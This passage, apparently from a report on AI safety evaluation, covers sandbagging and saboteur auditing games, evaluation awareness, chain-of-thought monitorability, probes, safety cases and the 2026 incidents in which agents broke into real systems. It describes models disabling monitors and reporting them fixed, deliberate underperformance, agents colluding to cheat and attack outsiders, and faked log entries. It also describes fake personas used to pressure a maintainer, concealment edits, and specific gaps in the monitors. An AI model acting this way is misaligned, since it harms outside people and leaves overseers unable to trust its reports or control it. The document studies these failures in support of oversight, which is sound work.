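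Real audits do raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could detect *sandbagging*, which is when a model hides how capable it is. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. After up to 160 hours of work, the testers had classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

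Training on a single correct example from the test was enough to restore both sandbaggers' full performance. This result is more encouraging than that of *Sleeper Agents*, where the training targeted the hidden behaviour less directly. But the same training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Developers who mainly want to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was.

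Anthropic has also tested a lighter version of its pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at the company and mixed them with two harmless ones. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, disabled the monitor's checks and reported that it was fixed. A researcher working with an automated auditor correctly classified all five models within two hours. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they did, which made them easier to catch.

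The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three. It produced about 2,100 transcripts and almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but the sabotage did not show up in the overall report or the average scores. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behaviour. A system card can therefore report a good average even when a few transcripts would alarm anyone who read them.

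### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults could be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly recognizable part of its internal activity. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may leave no such trace. Anthropic's saboteur models also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to the company, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

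But some features of these experiments make faults harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it. A model that learned to underperform on its own might write down its plan where testers could read it. The harmless models in Anthropic's game were also unusually badly behaved. All three saboteurs would have stood out from the company's released models by their scores alone.

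So the detection rates can't be applied to natural faults, which may be easier or harder to find. The games are more useful for comparing methods and identifying bad ones, since a method that misses a planted fault deserves little trust when it finds nothing in another model. As with faults planted to test human reviewers, finding every planted fault would not show that a method can find kinds nobody had thought to plant, or the deliberately undetectable flaws described in the section on proof. Auditors who tested models before release also did not foresee the break-ins of 2026.

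### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort test results. The model may look safer than it is because it behaves well only when tested, or more dangerous than it is because it takes a reckless action after working out that nothing in the test is real.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The score is the chance that the model or person rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Models can therefore recognize tests when asked, but they may not think about whether they are being tested, or act on it, when nobody asks.

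Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information from users (Schoen et al., *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. To examine whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' chains of thought. Models acted covertly less often when their reasoning described the situation as a test, and more often when that reasoning was removed. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

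Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite experiments on openly available models in which adding or removing such reasoning changed the models' answers little or not at all. The effect probably depends on the model and the task.

Measurements from 2026 of how often models mention being tested vary widely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six open models did so explicitly in at most 0.2% of their answers to one set of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra and 27.7% of samples from GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The figure for Astra was 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as it could.

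Apollo also ran a task in which models labelled data for research. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about 200 times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 of 100. Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often recognized the tests and Apollo had only three days.

Counting remarks also misses tests that a model recognizes without mentioning them. Donnelly and colleagues quote figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for two Claude models. Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%, but when the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Someone who counted only the remarks would have concluded that Opus 4.6 recognized fewer tests than Opus 4.5.

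This also complicates OpenAI's best evidence that Astra's improvement is real. The company had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's work. Astra took 53% fewer actions than Sol that a reasonable user would strongly object to. When OpenAI left out every case where either model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. Those cases therefore don't explain the improvement, but it could still come from a model recognizing a test without mentioning it.

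The AI Security Institute encountered the opposite problem when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 attempts, Astra tried to attack outside software projects, all of them simulated. When the rules explicitly prohibited using the internet, it tried such attacks in 2 of 500 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra never went beyond its permitted target in the company's own test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. Astra often considered whether the institute's exercises were simulations, and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in them. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the exercise was simulated, the institute's figure would overstate the danger. But other models have attacked real systems after wrongly deciding that those systems were fake.

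More realistic tests should reduce the problem in both directions. One way to measure realism is to show a judge a test and a real session and ask which is real. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test half the time. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) raised the rate at which the judge chose automated audits from 4.6% to 32.8% by giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code. The rate at which models cheated did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the older, less realistic audits. OpenAI's replayed coding tasks scored 42.6% on the realism measure.

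### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Much of this evidence comes from chains of thought, which are useful only if they reflect what the model is doing. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways they can mislead:

- The model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification for it.
- It may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words themselves say little about that computation.
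- It may encode its real reasoning in innocent-looking text.

To check whether a model's written reasoning omits something that affected its answer, testers can add a hint to the question and see whether the hint changes the answer without being mentioned in the reasoning. They can also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording was carrying hidden information.

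*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that developers have to show separately that a model's written reasoning is accurate and that a monitor can use it to catch misbehaviour. An accurate account may not help a monitor that can't follow it, and a partial account may still reveal a plan to delete files.

Training can hide a fault from tests that rely on reading a model's chain of thought. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reported that moderate penalties for bad intentions in the chain of thought improved behaviour. Under stronger penalties, models kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

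*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar effect in a later Google training run, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have seen a great improvement. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

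Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling what it writes there. In one set of tests, users told models to follow an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was of similar length, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. When Astra was told to think about anything except the question, its reasoning described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, and it then answered correctly.

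A model's ability to control its reasoning isn't evidence that it uses that ability to deceive. More of the loss in OpenAI's ordinary tests came from Astra writing less reasoning, since it can now do many more tasks with little or none. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour that takes a lot of planning should still leave evidence. When the company told Astra to sabotage software secretly, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt. But OpenAI designed that monitor to miss as little as possible, with little concern for false alarms, which a company watching millions of real tasks couldn't ignore.

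The decline varies by model. According to Davies and Bearman, Google found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models but no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic reported a slight increase in control over reasoning for Mythos 5.1.

### Reading a model's internal activity

If models write less of their reasoning down, testers can instead look at their *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The simplest tool is a *linear probe*. Researchers collect activations from two kinds of answers, such as honest and deceptive ones, and find the weighted sum of the activations that best separates them. They can then calculate the same sum for a new answer.

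Probes have had some success. Researchers used them to tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. In the sandbagging game, a probe for deception correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, but it also reacted to the honest models' double negatives, and the testers didn't know which readings to trust.

In the *AuditBench* experiments, tools that read or altered activations raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. They still helped with particular faults, such as quiet hostility to AI regulation. On one set of models with that fault, a tool that breaks activations into recognizable topics raised the number of successes in 16 attempts from one to eight. Prefilling with a helper, which needs no access to activations, succeeded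 15 times.

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether such tools can detect evaluation awareness that doesn't appear in a model's words. They trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, which gave them a nonverbal sign of that awareness. The model used the symbol in 99.7% of its answers to a well-known multiple-choice exam and 14.8% of its answers to real users' prompts. When the researchers told the model it was not being tested, the rate fell below 1% on every set of questions where they tried this.

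They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. On the same scale as before, where guessing scores 0.5, the best probe had a median score of 0.66 across four sets of prompts. Two more elaborate tools scored 0.72 and 0.63. On one of the four sets, none of the three reliably beat chance.

The symbol was an imperfect sign of whether the model had recognized a test. On one set of agent tasks, the model used it only 0.4% of the time even after the researchers had told it that it was being tested, so some of the tools' apparent mistakes may be cases where the symbol was wrong. A different technique may also do better. *Alignment fine-tuning induces conditional misalignment*, a post on LessWrong, mentions that the developers of natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences, detected unspoken evaluation awareness. Still, these results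 are a reason for caution about Anthropic's figures for how often its recent models took audits to be tests, because those figures also come from internal activity.

Activations may be more useful for changing a model's response than for reading it. Researchers can add a chosen pattern to the activations to make a model treat a prompt more, or less, like a test. In Donnelly's model, turning this recognition up raised the use of § on a set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%, and turning it down lowered the use to 0.2%. Developers can turn recognition down, repeat a safety test and see whether the model behaves worse, without knowing which prompts it had recognized. But on the multiple-choice exam, the model still marked 90.6% of its answers, so it may still recognize a test that is obvious enough.

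## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems

Between January and July 2026, AI agents taking security tests at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of organizations uninvolved in the tests. At both companies, the agents were assigned to hack a practice target, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. These conditions were unusual, but the incidents show what very capable but imperfect systems did when their actions had real effects.

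### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't allow a break-in. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had no part in the exercise.

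OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

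Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which led them to believe that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the flags alone would have been enough to pass.

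Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Cotra and the other two investigators believe the agents realized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

The agents coordinated their misbehavior, whereas the formula for expected harm treats faults as independent accidents. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others recruited agents that had little time left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. An agent that gives up its own task to help others cheat doesn't quite fit the earlier definition of a reckless action. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why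 they accepted each other's requests. A tester who ran one agent alone on a solvable task might have seen none of this.

Some agents also faked entries in the records, appearing to run one command while running another. The investigators found faked entries in about 7% of the records they examined, and all the fakes they found were small, obvious tests. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, but the same method would mislead a person who relied on the record.

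The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company and the investigators agreed on seven questions about a period that ended on July 13. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training from May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13, but both were out of scope.

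Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model. They had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that some of the AI analysts lied. OpenAI could also remove confidential details. METR acknowledges that it made some editing decisions partly because it wanted companies to remain willing to invite investigators, though the investigators stand by their conclusions. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more trustworthy than the account of the agents' motives.

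### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on July 30, reported that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Anthropic found a fourth in August. In every case, the model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional organization's computers. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that built the tests, had left the connection open.

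| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its own target unreachable, then took over an outsider's machine | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and, in one run, deleted a user's account | The company's server stopped responding |
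| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems after its own target shut down | It recognized that the company was real and stopped |

The damage was limited, partly by luck. All 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's software seem to have belonged to security companies that routinely scan new packages, and the public repository removed the software within an hour.

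In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models' chains of thought had described the internet as a simulation, and the company accepted those statements as genuine. It also found it encouraging that the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognized that its target was real.

Anthropic withdrew much of this account on September 9, writing that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". After more analysis, it diagnosed two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

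The best evidence of bias came when researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during its run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. It usually explained away the signs it noticed. For instance, it decided that a system clock set to 2026 proved the environment was staged, although the year really was 2026.

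The researchers also replayed parts of the run with changes. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software, clearer evidence that the target was real raised how often the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but did not significantly change what it did. Only telling it outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet made it abandon its original route. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time if that was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if it had taken three steps since.

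Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorized. It touched the company's system in about 69% of replays. That share fell to 23% when the researchers added a notice forbidding access, and to zero when they added a stronger note from the operator.

The good behaviour that had encouraged Anthropic in July was also partly luck. When researchers replayed the moment at which the research model recognized a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in each later set of ten actions, it would have done so within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but if its decisions were closely linked from one set to the next, it might never have done so.

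Telling the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty had a much larger effect. It then always ended the task within four steps of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but the command didn't work.

Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that a model had a goal beyond its task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it did. METR agreed to investigate independently, with wide access to records and staff, but it does not appear to have published its findings by early December, so the diagnosis is still Anthropic's own. METR's other recent work on Anthropic does not independently check that diagnosis. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's own report, and METR's November assessment was about how much AI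 speeds up research.

### The incident in Britain

Outside researchers did investigate another incident involving Mythos 5. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 were affected.

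AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake personas to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic's finding that its models concealed nothing therefore applies only to its own four incidents, not to Mythos 5 in general.

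Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this attack in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials, although it said the attack would harm a real person when they asked it directly. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 trials.

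The researchers also listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They think the models were probably trying to complete the assigned task rather than pursue some other goal, but they say this is difficult to establish.

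### How often the behaviour recurs

A few incidents can't show how common such behaviour is, so both organizations built simulations. In Anthropic's main scenario, a model could complete a hacking task only by going beyond the task's permitted limits. Across 150 runs, the company counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. A second scenario gave models ordinary technical work that they couldn't finish without testing or breaking the boundary of their sandbox, a sealed environment. AISI used 100 hacking scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

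| Model | Severe harm (Anthropic) | Attempted sandbox escape (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | – |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the table, did far better than Mythos 5 on all three measures. But they did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 at avoiding severe harm in Anthropic's hacking scenario. For that kind of task, at least, the newest models improved mainly by comparison with Mythos 5, which did unusually badly.

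These percentages don't estimate how often the models would do harm in ordinary use. The AI that ran Anthropic's scenarios was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the company doesn't know how often a real user's task would combine an impossible goal with unclear permission. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly concluded that something about its situation was fake, so Anthropic's rates might overstate how often the models would harm targets they believed were real. But the original incidents happened because models wrongly decided that real targets were fake, so a model's belief that its target is fake does little to excuse the harm.

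AISI's rates could be misleading in the opposite direction. Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's later models said this far more often. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the later models are better aligned or better at recognizing such tests, which weakens the main evidence that the fault has been corrected.

### What the checks missed

Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment this serious. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The audits did include milder examples of both faults, but these did not show how far a model would go in a run of 10 to 34 hours.

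The alignment tests had earlier been too coarse to distinguish clearly between two versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had trained. The first was trained on tasks meant to teach it limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The second was trained without these tasks and was also penalized for asking the user unnecessary questions. It scored slightly worse on the tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it for release. The company now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse.

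Checks after the event also had gaps. The first review, in which an AI agent searched the 141,006 runs, missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident among them only because it was gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring but not conclusive. Even if the scan's designers had not known about the four incidents, finding all four would be consistent with a method that detects only 47% of incidents.

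Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins. One monitor checks records afterwards, including the chain of thought, for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it also accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. When researchers gave it only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

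Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, though, since the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. Reading the chain of thought helped in that incident and hindered in the other, and a supervisor could not have known in advance which would happen. Mythos 5's reasoning described its plan openly but misrepresented the situation that made the plan bad, whereas the earlier worry about chains of thought was mostly that a model might hide a bad plan.

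Asking the model about possible harm was also unreliable. The share of answers in which Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read.

Anthropic also did not find a single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in training but did not become more common as training continued, so training did not seem to be rewarding them directly. In a later experiment, a broader set of tasks about limits reduced the median score for biased reasoning from 4 to 2 on a ten-point scale. This suggests a way to reduce the problem, but without knowing the cause, Anthropic can't be sure the next model won't develop it again.

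The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach by July 30 had not detected the intrusions either, and the January break-in remained undiscovered for about seven months. This is evidence that the uncaught share, u, can be high for skilled agents even when the people they attack have strong reason to look for intrusions. AISI's security staff did notice unusual traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour, but the agent had already been active for days.

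An average failure rate can be misleading if it includes runs in which the model had no opportunity to fail. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, where the internet connection was always open, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. The two rates cover different models and define failure differently. But many of Anthropic's runs may have had no working connection, so the rate among runs in which the model had an opportunity could have been very high.

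### Poor judgement or operating errors

On one interpretation, the incidents are what the argument for a peak in danger predicts, because the agents were skilled and persistent enough to get into real systems but their judgement was too poor to stop them. AISI's scenarios suggest that skill added to the danger. The rate of attempted attacks rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for the more capable Mythos 5, and from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. These increases are uncertain because Opus 4.8 often ran out of room before it could finish, and Astra usually recognized that it was in a simulation. But when Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the main reason was usually a practical obstacle, such as failing to open an account. A more skilled model with the same judgement would have faced fewer of these obstacles.

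The other interpretation is that people set the tests up badly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four separate model failures, because one partner had built all the tests. The models' task was to attack something, and Anthropic had told them that nothing they could reach was on the internet. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. All three organizations also report impossible or broken tasks, which engineers can fix.

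Operating errors explain why the agents had the opportunity, but not why, in the same simulated scenario, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs and Sonnet 5 in 12%. A single supplier can't explain the other cases either. AISI opened its internet connection on purpose, and some of its agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google. The incidents seem to have required both bad containment and bad judgement. Better containment would have prevented the harm in these tests, but containment is harder when an agent's job requires internet access.

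The incidents are weaker evidence about what happens at full capability. Mythos 5.1 did less harm than Mythos 5 in every simulation, although Anthropic considered it more capable, so greater capability doesn't have to bring worse judgement. But Mythos 5 could already recognize most of the evidence that its surroundings were real when it saw each piece separately. It lacked the disposition to act on that evidence when doing so would have meant abandoning its task. The argument that danger falls again at full capability assumes that a fully capable AI will have this disposition, but more skill would not have given it to Mythos 5.

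## What developers and outside auditors can now vouch for

Developers have to consider proofs, test results, monitoring records and incident reports together to decide whether a model is safe enough to use. Some now publish their reasoning and let outsiders review it.

### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence for it, an argument that connects the two, and the conditions under which the claim holds. For example, a shop that lets an AI agent issue refunds might claim that the agent cannot lose it more than $10,000 a day. The argument is that separate payment software limits each refund to $50 and each day's refunds to 200. The evidence is a proof or a thorough test of that software. The conditions are that the limits stay in place and the agent has no other way to spend money. If a manager raises the refund limit to $5,000, the agent could lose $1 million a day,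 and the safety case fails even though the agent hasn't changed.

To keep the higher limit, the shop would have to claim that the agent *will not* issue wrong refunds, even though it could. That claim requires evidence about the agent's judgement and goals, which is much harder to get than evidence about a spending limit.

*Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes how developers' arguments that advanced AI is safe change as systems become more powerful. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls such as monitoring would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, a developer might have to defer to AI advisers with a good record. Inability is the easiest to show, but that argument is also the first to fail, because developers are trying to make their systems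 more capable. Controls fail later, when a system becomes skilled enough to get around them.

Companies often combine these arguments. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 combines a claim about the results of the company's alignment tests with a claim that the model was unable to undermine those tests. The claim that the model will not do harm therefore rests partly on the claim that it cannot deceive its testers.

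### Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives the company's case for Claude Mythos Preview. It concerns harm that the model might do on its own inside Anthropic, and leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. The company examined six routes to a later catastrophe:

- doing safety research badly on purpose, across many projects
- undermining particular pieces of safety research
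- hiding weaknesses in code for a future misaligned model to use
- corrupting the training data of future models
- copying itself out of the company and running independently
- running inside the company without permission.

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview probably wouldn't attempt any of the six routes, and that it couldn't reliably succeed in secret on its first attempt. The company no longer argued that the model lacked the skill for any of them. It thought the model might be able to do everything they require if nobody monitored it and it could fail and try again. The company also couldn't rule out any route based on the model's limited access alone.

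| Claim | Some of the evidence | A known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training was unlikely to produce hidden harmful goals | Training monitors caught about 90% of the kinds of cheating in a test | When Mythos Preview could rewrite the examples repeatedly, about 40% escaped a severe rating |
| The model couldn't reliably hide such goals | It completed only about 3.8% of secret side tasks unnoticed when it reasoned at length | It could probably tell that these were tests |
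| An audit would probably expose them | Audits had detected deliberately misaligned models in earlier exercises | The latest audit missed a model that sabotaged code only after using the same memory file in several sessions |
| Monitors would catch most attempts | The current monitor flagged 97% of attempts at secret side tasks made with written reasoning | It caught almost none of the attacks that used a human tester's best strategy |
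| Staff would notice bad work | People checked the model's work on everything critical | Anthropic expected such checks to weaken as models became more reliable |

Several of these claims depend on the model being bad at keeping secrets. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the audit has missed a harmful goal, and monitors miss 1% of harmful acts. If these failures are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000. But a model that hid its goal from the audit is probably good at hiding and might evade the monitors half the time, which would raise the chance to one in 200.

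Anthropic also argued that a misaligned model would probably attack more than once, giving monitors several chances to catch it. If a model decides independently at each of many opportunities, the chance that it attacks exactly once is at most about 37%, so it is more likely to attack either never or at least twice. That is correct, but much of the remaining probability is the chance that it never attacks. At the attack rate that makes a single attack most likely, the chances are about 37% for no attacks, 37% for one and 26% for more. A model that does attack therefore has a 58% chance of doing so exactly once. Anthropic doubted that a model could tune its rate so precisely, but a model with a lower rate would be even less likely to attack twice. The argument is much stronger for frequent sabotage than for one rare, well-chosen act.

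Misbehaviour was also harder to detect in longer transcripts. On a set of difficult examples, the current monitor caught 87%. When the testers added 200,000 tokens of harmless activity before each example, it caught 63%, and when they added the same amount afterwards as well, it caught 32%. In practice the monitor runs many times during a long job, so the last figure is probably too low.

People see only a small part of what the monitors flag. For one of the two main monitors, a second stage discards 95% of the flagged records, and about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. In two incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted many computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for scheming along the six routes to catastrophe rather than for recklessness.

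The monitoring also left out most evaluations, although the company kept records of them. Three months later, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into outside companies' systems during evaluations.

Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It gave no probability, so readers can't tell whether "very low" is closer to a one in 1,000 chance of permanently losing control of AI or one in a million. Using the earlier valuation of $1 quadrillion, the expected loss would be $1 trillion at one in 1,000 and $1 billion at one in a million.

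On April 7, Anthropic wrote that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later it narrowed this claim to "significant improvement" on the kinds of failure it had already found in Mythos Preview. It acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security, and wrote that this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

Several changes would undermine the April verdict even if nobody caught a model scheming. A model might become much better at keeping secrets, or learn about weaknesses in the monitors that Anthropic has kept out of the public version. A new tool or form of memory might trigger behaviour not seen in earlier use. Staff might also stop checking the model's work because it was usually right, and the experiments on supervisors suggest this could happen without anyone deciding on it.

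### What the later reports concede

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had corrected the rating in the summary of Mythos 5's system card from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. Such broad ratings give little indication of whether risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

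Anthropic left its rating for automated research, in which AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI, at "low". But it was less confident than before because its best tests had *saturated*, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger. A test is saturated when models score so well that it can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. A developer can argue that a model lacks a worrying ability if it scores 30% on a test where the threshold for concern is 80%, but the test can't support that argument once every new model scores 99%.

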